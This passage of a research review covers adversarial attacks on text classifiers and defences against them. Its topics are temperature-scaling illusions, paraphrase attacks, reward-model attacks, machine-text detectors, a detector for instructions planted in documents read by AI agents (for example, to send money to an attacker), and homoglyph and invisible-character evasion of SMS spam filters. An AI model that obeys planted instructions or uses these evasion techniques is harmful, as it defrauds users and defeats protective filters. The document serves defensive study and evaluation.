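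Li and colleagues also tested how well the defences work when the defender does not know the attacker's synonyms. In the main comparison, the attackers took synonyms from one word-vector table and the defenders from another. When the defenders had the attacker's list instead, accuracy on news under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Much of the robustness reported in the original studies of these methods probably depended on having the attacker's list.

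### The illusion of robustness

TTSO, which Raina and colleagues had proposed, produced by far the largest gains in the 2025 benchmark. Their own tests suggest that a better attack removes most of this kind of gain.

The method divides the raw scores by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities during training:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{l_{\text{pos}}/T}}{e^{l_{\text{pos}}/T} + e^{l_{\text{neg}}/T}}$$

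Here the two values of l are the raw scores and T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary training. In the invented film review, the raw scores differ by 2.0, which gives the positive class a probability of 0.88. With a temperature of 10, the same difference gives 0.55, so training pushes the scores further apart. They have to differ by 20 to give 0.88 again.

When the classifier is in use, it no longer divides by 10, so a difference of 20 gives a probability about two billionths below 1. If an attacker replaces "superb" with a weaker word and the difference falls to 18, the probability is 15 billionths below 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both values to exactly 1. An attack program that relies on probabilities therefore cannot detect that the replacement has brought the review closer to the wrong label, and it may discard a useful replacement or concentrate on the wrong words.

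Raina and colleagues demonstrated the effect by multiplying the raw scores of an ordinary DeBERTa model by a large constant. This never changes which label has the highest score, so the new classifier gives the same answer as the old one to every text and cannot be more robust than it. Yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, which they call an illusion of robustness. They also compared how the attack ranked the words of each review for the two versions. The correlation averaged only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

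An attacker can undo the trick by calibrating the scores. They collect some labelled texts, find the single temperature that makes the classifier's probabilities fit those labels best, and run the attack on the rescaled probabilities. They then send the altered texts to the original classifier. Used this way, TextFooler brought the accuracy of the inflated model back down to 17.8%. The attacker needs the raw scores, or probabilities precise enough to recover them.

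Developers can create the same illusion by accident. One adversarial training method, DDi-AT, seemed to keep 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, but calibration reduced this to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a routine step that rescales every training update to the same length. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, produced an apparent accuracy of 47.2%, which fell to 18.8% after calibration. The small gains from PGD and FreeLB without the rescaling step did not shrink under calibration, so they appear to be real.

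#### How much of the temperature method's gain survives

Raina and colleagues applied the same check to training with a temperature of 200. The figures are for DeBERTa on one-sentence film reviews. All the attacks replace words except DeepWordBug, which edits characters.

| Attack | Ordinary training, calibrated attack | High temperature, standard attack | High temperature, calibrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
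| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |

Under TextFooler, only about 8 of the 38 points of apparent gain are real. That is still more than PGD achieved on these reviews, and clean accuracy fell by just one point. On news, however, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under the calibrated attack from 29.5% to 23.5%, although it helped when Raina and colleagues used about a tenth of the training data. On tweets it made almost no difference.

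These results cast doubt on the figures in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, which describes attacks with default settings. Those settings use the classifier's probabilities without adjustment. For BERT on the same one-sentence reviews that Raina and colleagues used, Wang and Lin report that a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 3.9% to 35.3%. With the same model and temperature but a calibrated attack, Raina and colleagues measured a rise from 21.0% to 25.9%. The comparison is rough because the two undefended figures differ considerably, even though both teams used the library's defaults. Still, a gain of 5 points is a more believable estimate than 31.

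Wang and Lin explain the method's success differently, arguing that it corrects the classifier's overconfidence by softening its predictions. That describes the probabilities during training, but the classifier is then used without the division by 10, which makes its probabilities more extreme. Their addition in TTSO++ changes very little. It adds half the entropy of the predicted probabilities to the temperature, and with two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and about 10.35.

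It is unclear why high-temperature training gives any real protection. Raina and colleagues suggest that when the raw scores are further apart, an attack has to move them further. But if training simply makes all scores ten times as large, each replacement also moves them ten times as far, so the attack is no harder. The real gain must come from some other change in what the model learns. Raina and colleagues leave a full explanation to later work.

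Calibration adapts an attack to one known obstacle, so a stronger adaptive attack might remove more of the remaining 8 points. For classifiers with extremely low confidence, choosing the temperature by how well an attack succeeded worked better than fitting it to the labels. A label-only attack like those of Guo and colleagues, which does not use confidence scores, would be another good test.

#### Votes can hide the same signal

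An ensemble that reports vote shares poses a similar problem for attack programs. Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy on news under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the raw scores for its reworded copies and 78.6% when it counted their votes. As in the image experiments of Devvrit and colleagues, small changes in the scores seldom change a vote, so the attack program has little signal to guide it. Li and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this and recommend averaging the scores when testing such defences.

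Voting is still useful because an attacker who can obtain only vote shares faces a harder search. But the 78.6% measures how one attack program performed against voting, and an attack that works from labels alone might do much better.

### What robustness costs

Whether a defence lowers clean accuracy depends on the method. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT mostly left clean accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly in both benchmarks. PGD's gain of 1.1 points on SST2 amounts to 20 reviews, which could easily be chance.

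Methods that train a classifier to give the same answer for a group of synonyms tend to lose more accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, ASCC lost 4.3 points on IMDB and DNE lost 1.7. These losses are smaller than the eight points Jia and colleagues lost with interval bound training on the same kind of reviews. They are also not inevitable, since Raina and colleagues found that ASCC lost about one point on short reviews and nothing on news. Accuracy and robustness can improve together. In Li and colleagues' tests, FreeLB++ gained 0.6 points on news and 1.1 on IMDB and was the most robust method under TextFooler.

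Longer training is a more consistent drawback. Wang and Lin measured training time on three datasets. PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, TAVAT 2.6 to 4.2 times and FreeLB 2.2 to 3.1 times. Label smoothing and temperature scaling added at most about 20%.

Attacking real texts can take even longer. Yoo and Qi needed 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews with A2T, or about six seconds each. At A2T's initial success rate of 42.9%, producing 4,000 altered reviews takes about 9,300 attempts, or about 15 hours at that speed. As the classifier becomes more robust, more attempts fail and each round takes longer. However, the work is easy to divide among several processors.

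PGD, FreeLB and A2T add computation only during training, so the resulting classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one. DNE and SAFER, however, have to classify many copies of every text they receive.

### Transfer between attacks in scoring models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, published in February 2026, tests more systematically whether training on one attack protects against others. It studies scoring models rather than classifiers, so the results depend on which of several texts scores highest. Two of the three models rank search results, and the third is a reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers so that the ratings can be used to train it. An attack on the reward model succeeds if an altered bad answer scores higher than the good answer to the same question.

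The attacks used an unusually long search, trying 256 altered versions at each step, keeping the best 16 and continuing for up to 512 steps. Against a search model, adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks with misspellings and other simple slips from 72% to 9% in a shorter search of 128 steps. With the full search, it reduced the rate only from 99.7% to 78%.

The table gives attack success rates against the reward model after different kinds of training. Gradient-guided swaps use the model's internals to choose new tokens. The fifth column gives the average number of steps the context-aware attack took, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps.

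| Training | Slips | Gradient-guided swaps | Context-aware swaps | Steps for context-aware swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 49 | 2.33% |
| On slips | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 71 | 1.79% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 76 | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 66 | 1.99% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 74 | 0.03% |
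| On paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 61 | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 83 | 0.03% |

No training method in the table stopped context-aware swaps. The most effective one increased the number of steps the attack took from 49 to 83. Training on gradient-guided swaps at a much higher strength reduced the attack's success rate to 90%. As with A2T on SNLI, resistance to other replacements carried over only weakly to words chosen by a language model.

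However, these attacks had far more freedom than one that has to preserve meaning. In a printed example, a search model ranked a passage about trees first for a question about caffeine after 113 context-aware swaps. The swaps had turned the second half of the passage into broken prose about coffee and muscles. It was still a bad answer, but it was less irrelevant than before, so some of the "successes" probably reflect real changes of content. Success rates would presumably be lower against a spam filter or a hate-speech detector, where the attacker has to keep the message intact.

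Training on paraphrases helped little. A language model rewrote each text, and training penalised any difference between the scores of the original and the rewritten version. This slightly slowed the attacks on the reward model but made one of the search models easier to fool with slips and gradient-guided swaps. A paraphrase is fluent and keeps the content, so training on one probably does little to prepare a model for the odd word combinations that these attacks produce.

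The combined method mixes slips, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and PGD, but not paraphrases. It was the most robust overall, and for the reward model it also matched or beat each specialised method against that method's own attack. The reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, and both search models improved slightly. Training on several kinds of attack looks like the best choice for a developer who cannot predict which attack to expect, although it does not defend against context-aware replacements.

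### Larger models

Size alone does not reliably make a classifier robust to word replacement. The largest model that Wang and Lin tested, BGE-M3, has about five times as many parameters as BERT, but both had 6.59% accuracy on SST2 under TextFooler. The two models also differ in design and training, so this is only weak evidence about size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* provides a better comparison because it tests three reward models from one family. Context-aware swaps fooled the 1-billion-parameter model 95% of the time, the 3-billion model 90% and the 8-billion model 94%.

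*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied model size in much more detail, with classifiers from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Its attacks append 10 to 25 tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of the text rather than replacing words. A spammer could do this easily, but the results may not carry over to attacks that swap in synonyms.

Without adversarial training, the effect of a classifier's size on its robustness depended on the task. The main attack, GCG, which uses gradients to choose tokens, fooled the smallest film-review classifier almost every time and the largest one in its family less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

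Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. After five rounds, attack success rates on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and with more rounds they fell below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but used more computation overall because each round took much more.

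Larger models also generalised better to some changes in where the attacker inserted tokens. After training on attacks at the end of a spam message, the large classifiers kept most of their robustness when the same attack method inserted the tokens nine tenths of the way through. Small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the same method inserted the tokens at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect classifiers of any size.

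Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For a spam classifier of a given size, doubling the computation for adversarial training meant an attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. If both sides keep doubling their computation, the attacker's success rate therefore rises. Larger models took more computation to attack relative to the computation used to train them. If that trend continues, the defender would eventually have the advantage, though this extrapolates from one kind of attack. In practice, the defender also benefits from training the model only once, while an attacker who tailors the tokens to each message has to repeat the computation every time.

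## Experiments with paraphrase attacks

Defences built on synonym lists, such as ASCC and DNE, work word by word. A paraphrase can change a text's length and word order, so some of its words may have no counterpart in the original. No list can contain all such rewordings, so a defender cannot search them all, and certificates for word replacement usually do not cover them. In practice, a language model has to write the example paraphrases, and the defence depends on which ones it writes.

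Paraphrases also make it harder to check that the label still applies. With a synonym swap, a reader can compare two words, but with a paraphrase they have to compare two whole texts, and a change in one detail may alter the label. Automated measures can miss such changes too. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, point out that a common similarity measure gives a high score to "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop". They instead use a model to estimate the probability that each text implies the other, and average the two results. This catches more changes of meaning, but it still relies on one model to assess text written by another.

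### Training a paraphrase model against a classifier

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrase model to fool a classifier, which an ordinary paraphrase model does only by accident. The model rewrites a text and receives a larger reward the more the rewrite lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label. Training makes rewrites with high rewards more likely. If automatic checks reject a rewrite, the reward is zero. A penalty keeps the model close to the original paraphraser so that it still writes sensible English.

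The paraphrase model exploited gaps in these checks. It learned to write very short sentences and to soften a review by adding "however" or "nonetheless", so the researchers added rules against both. It also produced double negatives, phone numbers and fragments in other languages.

In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024), a paraphraser wrote 48 versions of each text, and an attack succeeded if at least one version passed the checks and fooled the classifier. Training the paraphraser raised the success rate from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. A word-replacement attack under the same checks reached 93.9% on the reviews, but needed an average of 976 queries per text. The paraphraser needed 48 queries per text plus those made during training, so its advantage is largest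 for an attacker with many texts to alter.

People then judged a small sample of the successful rewrites of financial news. The true label still applied to 59% of the trained paraphraser's rewrites, 50% of the word-replacement attack's and all of the untrained paraphraser's. Every altered text had passed the automatic checks, including those for contradiction and similarity of meaning, so the checks missed a large share of the changed labels. The 88.1% success rate is therefore too high. It is hard to say by how much, because an attack needs only one valid version to succeed, and an average of 28 of the 48 versions fooled the classifier.

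In a task that sorts questions by the type of answer required, the model made an easily overlooked change, from "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?". Roth and colleagues present this as an example that keeps the meaning. But the answer to the first question is a place, while the answer to the second could be directions, which would have a different label.

A defender can train a classifier on rewrites like these. Calling it "robust to paraphrase" could then mean that it resists new rewrites from the paraphraser used in training, rewrites from a different paraphraser, or an adaptive attack, in which a paraphraser keeps revising a text in response to the classifier's outputs. Studies often test only one of these and describe the result as general robustness.

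### Paraphrases like those used in training

Kassem and Saad trained a paraphraser in much the same way as Roth and colleagues, then trained new classifiers on the original training data plus the paraphraser's rewrites. They used five classifiers and datasets of film reviews, news, hate speech and offensive tweets. On rewrites from the same method, BERT's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.3% and a large DeBERTa model's from 34.7% to 47.8%. The five classifiers gained about 8 percentage points on average. Accuracy on unaltered text changed little and rose more often than it fell.

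Mislabelled examples may have limited the gain. Three annotators judged 36 of the altered film reviews and found that 72% had kept their sentiment. If that share is typical, even a perfect classifier would score only about 72% on such a test, and more than a quarter of the added training examples might be mislabelled. Two older paraphrase methods kept the label in only 51.5% and 32.2% of their rewrites.

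Adding ordinary paraphrases to the training data helped much less. When Kassem and Saad used a paraphraser they had not trained against the classifier, accuracy on its rewrites changed by less than two points. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* likewise found little benefit from training on paraphrases, though it tested against other kinds of attack.

#### The 2025 shared task

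Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, describe a competition to detect machine-written text. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The test covered eight kinds of writing, such as news, recipes and poetry, with machine texts from 11 language models. The organisers altered the machine texts in 11 ways, including paraphrasing, and the teams had the code for all of them. The organisers produced the paraphrases without using any detector.

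The organisers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts, then measured its detection rate, the share of machine-written texts that it caught. The three lowest detection rates, averaged over the submissions and the organisers' baselines, were 60.6% for paraphrases, 61.3% for synonym swaps and 49.2% for homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes.

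The averages also make paraphrase look more damaging than it was. The same detectors caught only about 69% of unaltered machine texts on average, because several were poor. The five detectors from the two leading teams still caught about 92% to 96% of paraphrased texts, compared with over 99% of unaltered ones. Knowing the attack in advance evidently helped the best teams a great deal. A program can often convert homoglyphs back to ordinary letters before classification, but it cannot recover the original wording of a paraphrase.

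Machine-text detection is an unusual test of paraphrase because a machine also wrote the paraphrase. The "machine-written" label therefore stays correct, and the new text may contain additional signs of machine writing. Binoculars, a baseline that measures how predictable a text is to language models, caught 79.0% of unaltered texts and 80.3% of paraphrases, but only 43.5% of texts with synonym swaps. Paraphrasing would not help a spam filter in this way, since rewriting a spam message by machine adds no new sign that it is spam.

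Some submissions were ensembles, with mixed results:

| Ensemble | Unaltered texts caught | Paraphrased texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT v1.1, two models of writing style | 91.8% | 57.7% |
| LuxVeri, two versions of RoBERTa | 82.6% | 78.1% |
| MOSAIC-5, several language models | 74.5% | 70.3% |

The LuxVeri team also entered a single RoBERTa model, which caught 77.9% of the paraphrases, so its ensemble added almost nothing against this attack. Under homoglyphs, the single model did much better than the ensemble (90.4% against 41.7%). These comparisons give no sign that combining models in itself protects against paraphrase, though they do not rule out that a better ensemble could.

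The detectors may also have relied on quirks of the dataset. In a manual check, the organisers found that all the machine-written recipes had numbered steps while none of the human ones did. Removing the most obvious quirks lowered a RoBERTa detector's score from 92.7% to 89.7%. Dugan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to more varied paraphrases.

### A paraphraser the detector has not met

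GREATER, a detector of machine-written text, provides the best evidence that robustness can carry over to a new paraphraser. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained it alongside an attack program that replaces words, using a second model to estimate which ones matter. The attack stops once the detector's classification changes, then restores any original words it can without reversing that change. The detector trains on the original and altered texts with equal weight, and the attack program learns from the detector's outputs. Both are updated at every step, so the detector trains on harder examples as it improves.

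The researchers trained the detector without paraphrases, then tested it on texts paraphrased by DIPPER, a separate program that reorders, merges and splits sentences. The table gives attack success rates against detectors built on the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa. RADAR is an earlier method that trains a detector and a paraphraser against each other.

| Training | Fixed paraphrases | TextFooler | GREATER's word attack |
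|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 72.3% | 96.6% |
| On character and formatting edits | 54.7% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| On paraphrases | 6.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| RADAR | 2.1% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| GREATER | 3.5% | 6.1% | 46.1% |

Training on paraphrases worked very well against paraphrases of the same kind but hardly helped against TextFooler. GREATER defended against paraphrases slightly better than paraphrase training did, although it was not trained on any. TAVAT, which perturbs word vectors, lowered the success rate of paraphrase attacks only to 65.9%, so not every form of adversarial training carries over to paraphrases.

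The training seems to have worked because the attack program adapted as the detector changed. When Li and colleagues trained the detector on a fixed set of altered texts instead, paraphrases still succeeded 34.1% of the time after six passes through the data. When both the attack program and the detector changed, the rate fell from 57.6% after the first pass to 3.5% after the sixth.

The 3.5% result depends heavily on the underlying language model. GREATER training also improved seven other models, but the success rate of paraphrase attacks after training ranged from 1.7% for a large XLM-RoBERTa to 43.4% for a large ALBERT.

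The other attacks that GREATER had not seen included invisible characters, words translated into other languages, human-written openings, and prompts that asked for a more human style. None succeeded more than 9% of the time. The paper's average success rate of 1.8% for this group, which also includes the paraphrases, somewhat overstates the benefit of the defence, because two of the prompt-based attacks almost never fooled the undefended detector either.

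Another weakness of attack success rates is that they count only machine-written texts that pass as human, so a detector that labelled every text machine-written would score a perfect 0%. The shared task avoided this by fixing the false-alarm rate. GREATER's overall accuracy was 72.9% on German texts and 66.2% on Urdu texts, compared with 68.3% and 56.0% for the undefended detector. It evidently does not label every text machine-written, but these figures do not show how often it mislabels human-written texts.

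In GREATER's adaptive tests, TextFooler and four other word-replacement programs queried the defended detector directly and succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. GREATER's own attack still succeeded 46.1% of the time, even though the detector had been trained against it, but needed about 191 queries per text instead of 63. The low rates for the older programs therefore partly reflect weaker searches. DIPPER did not use the detector's outputs to choose its wording, so the 3.5% is evidence about a new paraphraser, not one that searches for the detector's mistakes.

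### A paraphraser that searches against the defended system

In August 2026, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik tested this more demanding case in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Their detector protects AI agents, which are programs that read web pages, emails and other documents while carrying out a user's request. An attacker can plant an instruction in a document, for example to send money to the attacker's account. The detector labels each sentence as harmless or malicious and deletes the malicious ones before the agent reads the document.

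A fixed language model turns each sentence into a vector. Because whether a sentence is suspicious depends on the request and the surrounding text, a second vector records how much adding the sentence changes the combined representation of the request and document. The researchers train only a small neural network, which classifies the sentence using the two vectors, 2,048 numbers in total.

They tried two kinds of adversarial training. One perturbs the numbers for each malicious sentence, much as PGD does with word vectors, but in a single step. The other trains on paraphrases that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, wrote in advance without consulting the detector. It produced up to 21 versions of each malicious instruction, in seven styles. Both kinds of training minimise the same mixture of losses:

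$$\alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{orig}}$$

L_orig is the loss on the original examples, L_adv is the loss on the altered ones, and α sets the weight of L_adv. The altered examples have 1% of the weight when α is 0.01, and the detector has no adversarial training when α is 0.

The fixed attack used the same standard wording every time, so it did not test paraphrase. In the adaptive attack, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote the malicious instruction over six rounds, with feedback after each attempt on whether the defended agent had obeyed. The adaptive attack therefore tests a new paraphraser and a feedback-guided search at the same time.

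The table shows the adaptive results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. "Tasks completed" is the share of users' tasks that the agent finished without an attack, which measures the loss of usefulness. The researchers generated their training data from examples in AgentDojo. AgentDyn has longer tasks and tools that the detector had not seen.

| Training | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attack success |
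|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| α = 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Perturbed vectors, α = 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| Perturbed vectors, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Perturbed vectors, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
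| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against any of these detectors on AgentDojo, and it succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on AgentDyn. Without a detector, it succeeded 59.6% of the time on AgentDojo and 50.0% on AgentDyn. Testing only with fixed attacks can be badly misleading. PIGuard, another trained filter, also stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but 26.7% of the adaptive ones got through.

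The ordinary detector provided most of the protection without any adversarial training, cutting adaptive attack success on AgentDojo from 52.5% to 8.0%. Adversarial training on paraphrases with α at 0.01 halved the remaining attack success rate, a reduction well beyond the variation between training runs. The agent also completed about seven percentage points fewer tasks.

The results on AgentDyn are much less encouraging. Adversarial training lowered attack success from 8.6% to 6.5%, a reduction small enough to be chance, and the share of tasks completed fell by more than ten points. Liu and colleagues emphasise that adversarial training keeps attack success below 10%, but it was already below 10% without the training. With α at 0.05, attacks rarely worked, but the detector deleted so much of what the agent needed to read that it finished almost none of its tasks.

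The effect of light adversarial training on task completion in AgentDyn is also uncertain. The share of completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 23.3% when the ordinary detector's threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.75, although a higher threshold should make the detector delete fewer sentences and leave the agent more useful. The 36.7% may therefore be a lucky result, in which case adversarial training with a small α reduces task completion by less than it appears to in the table.

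The best setting also varied between kinds of task. Training on paraphrases with α at 0.05 reduced adaptive attack success to zero on both banking tasks (from 5.6%) and travel tasks (from 4.3%). Usefulness did not fall on banking tasks, but the share of travel tasks completed fell from 50% to about 12%. An operator would have to measure this trade-off on their own data before choosing α.

Perturbed vectors worked nearly as well as real paraphrases, which is surprising after TAVAT's poor result against DIPPER. The difference may be because TAVAT changes the vectors of individual words, while this method changes a summary of the whole sentence. Two sentences with the same meaning may have similar summaries even if they share few words. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but if it is correct, perturbing vectors would be an easier alternative to writing paraphrases.

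These success rates are not directly comparable with those for other classifiers, because an attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and the agent then followed its instructions. The detector may therefore have missed more instructions than the table shows. The search was also short, at six rounds, and an attacker who trained a paraphraser against the detector, as Roth and colleagues did against undefended classifiers, might find more weaknesses.

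Liu and colleagues tested a single classifier, so their results provide no evidence about ensembles. The ensembles in the shared task were tested only on fixed paraphrases. ARHOCD, which averages over rewordings, was tested against an attack that rephrased passages, but it is unclear whether that attack queried the whole system. So no ensemble in these studies has clearly passed a test against a paraphraser that searches for the ensemble's mistakes. Such a test should be possible, because the training method of Roth and colleagues needs only a probability for the correct label, which an ensemble can provide by averaging its members' probabilities.

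## A test of spam filters in use

Most experiments described so far attacked classifiers that researchers had trained themselves. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (September 2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues tested filters that people have on their phones, then tried adversarial training and ensembles as defences.

### The filters and the altered messages

Salman and colleagues tested three phone apps (Mezo on Android, SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone) and three online services that rate any text for spam. They also downloaded 33 public models; 11 of these ran, and seven were more than 80% accurate. They trained seven more classifiers: a small BERT with four layers, an LSTM, a convolutional network, fastText (which builds word vectors from pieces of words) and three simpler models that use only which words a message contains.

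The test set had 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. Salman and colleagues made visible and invisible edits to a sample of 300 spam messages. The visible edits put a space inside a word, changed one letter, or replaced a word with a near neighbour. These changed only common spam keywords and left links and phone numbers intact. The invisible edits inserted characters that do not show on a screen or replaced letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs), such as the Cyrillic "а".

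Such tricks are useful to a spammer only if they arrive intact. The researchers sent ten messages of each invisible type to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both SMS and its successor RCS. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact. A third trick, which uses control characters to reverse the order of the displayed text, did not, so it is left out below. For the app tests, the researchers used a new SIM card so no filter could block a message because of its sender's history. A real spammer would also have to get past the phone company's filters.

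### Apps that miss more than half of altered spam

The table gives the share of spam that each app caught.

| Spam messages | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Word replaced | 72.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Letter deleted | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Space inside a word | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% |

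Mezo was clearly the best app on unaltered spam, but replacing letters with look-alikes removed its advantage. Putting a space inside a keyword, which anyone can do, was almost as damaging. Salman and colleagues reported their findings to the developers six months before publication and received no reply.

The three online services did badly even without an attack. SpamHunter caught 14.6% of spam and OOPSpam 31.3%. Plino caught 83.4% but also flagged 65.0% of legitimate messages. Their makers designed them for email or general text, which may partly explain these results. Salman and colleagues write that every system they tested was vulnerable to altered messages, but they report no attack results for these three.

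Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. One public model caught 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages but 99.7% of the unaltered messages in the attack sample, which was supposedly drawn at random from the same 5,000. Chance cannot explain such a large gap. The more precise percentages reported for some ensembles also cannot come from 300 messages, though they would fit 392. Comparisons within the attack test are therefore safer than comparisons between it and the larger test.

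### Adversarial training of BERT

For adversarial training, Salman and colleagues altered 10% of the training spam with every type of edit, added the results to the training data and retrained BERT. Clean accuracy fell from 99.33% to 98.93%. They also trained a version on only two types of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters, to see whether it became robust to the other types too. The table again gives the share of spam caught.

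| Spam messages | Ordinary training | Trained on two edits | Trained on all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Letter inserted | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Word replaced | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

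Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a family of edits but much less well to look-alike letters, which change a character's underlying code. The first half of this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the spam with visible edits and had little room to improve. Training on two edits produced half the improvement of full training against spaces inside words (2.3 of 4.6 points) and two thirds against look-alikes (38.4 of 58.2 points). Transfer to look-alikes was substantial, and much better than transfer between word-replacement attacks on short texts, but after this training BERT still missed a fifth of the look-alike messages.

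The 99.5% for full training may be too high. Salman and colleagues say in one passage that the spam they altered for training came from the training set, and in another that it came from the test set. If it came from the test set, BERT may have seen some of the test messages in training. They state that this did not happen for the version trained on two edits.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured how well a program can undo such tricks before classification, using nine detectors of machine-written text. Deleting invisible characters and standardising the text restored 97% of the documents exactly. On one of the paper's two datasets, a table of 47 look-alike characters brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its original level. A much larger table undid more of the substitutions but made four detectors flag more unaltered human writing. Cleaning could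 not reverse synonym swaps. Salman and colleagues did not test cleaning, so it is unclear how much it would reduce BERT's weakness against look-alikes.

### Ensembles by voting rule and size

Salman and colleagues combined their own classifiers and the public models under three rules: flag-if-any (which they call minority voting), majority vote and flag-only-if-all. The three-member ensemble of their own classifiers contains BERT, fastText and the LSTM. The mixed ensemble replaces the ordinary BERT with the one trained on two edits. The middle columns show the share of spam with look-alike letters that each ensemble caught. The last column shows the share of unaltered legitimate messages that each ensemble wrongly flagged under flag-if-any.

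| Ensemble | Flag-if-any | Majority vote | Flag-only-if-all | False alarms, flag-if-any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, 3 members | 83.4% | 45.4% | 18.4% | 2.86% |
| Own, 5 members | 85.0% | 31.6% | 5.1% | 11.26% |
| Own, 7 members | 85.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% | 11.36% |
| Public, 3 members | 45.2% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 0.82% |
| Public, 5 members | 81.9% | 34.7% | 15.3% | 13.80% |
| Public, 7 members | 83.4% | 24.7% | 7.9% | 13.90% |
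| Mixed, 3 members | 88.6% | 48.6% | 20.6% | 2.94% |

Adding classifiers makes the majority vote worse here because the added ones are weak. In the earlier voting example, a majority did better than one filter because each filter stopped 70% of attacks. Against look-alikes, the three best of the researchers' own classifiers cast an average of 1.5 spam votes per message, short of the two needed for a majority. All seven together cast an average of 2.1, when a majority needs four. The random forest, one of the simpler models, caught 7.1% of these messages.

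Flag-if-any always catches at least as much spam as the stricter rules, so only the size of the gain is informative. Separately, BERT, fastText and the LSTM caught 41.3%, 33.4% and 72.4% of the look-alike spam. If they failed independently, at least one would catch 89%. Together they actually caught 83.4%, so they share some failures, but not most of them.

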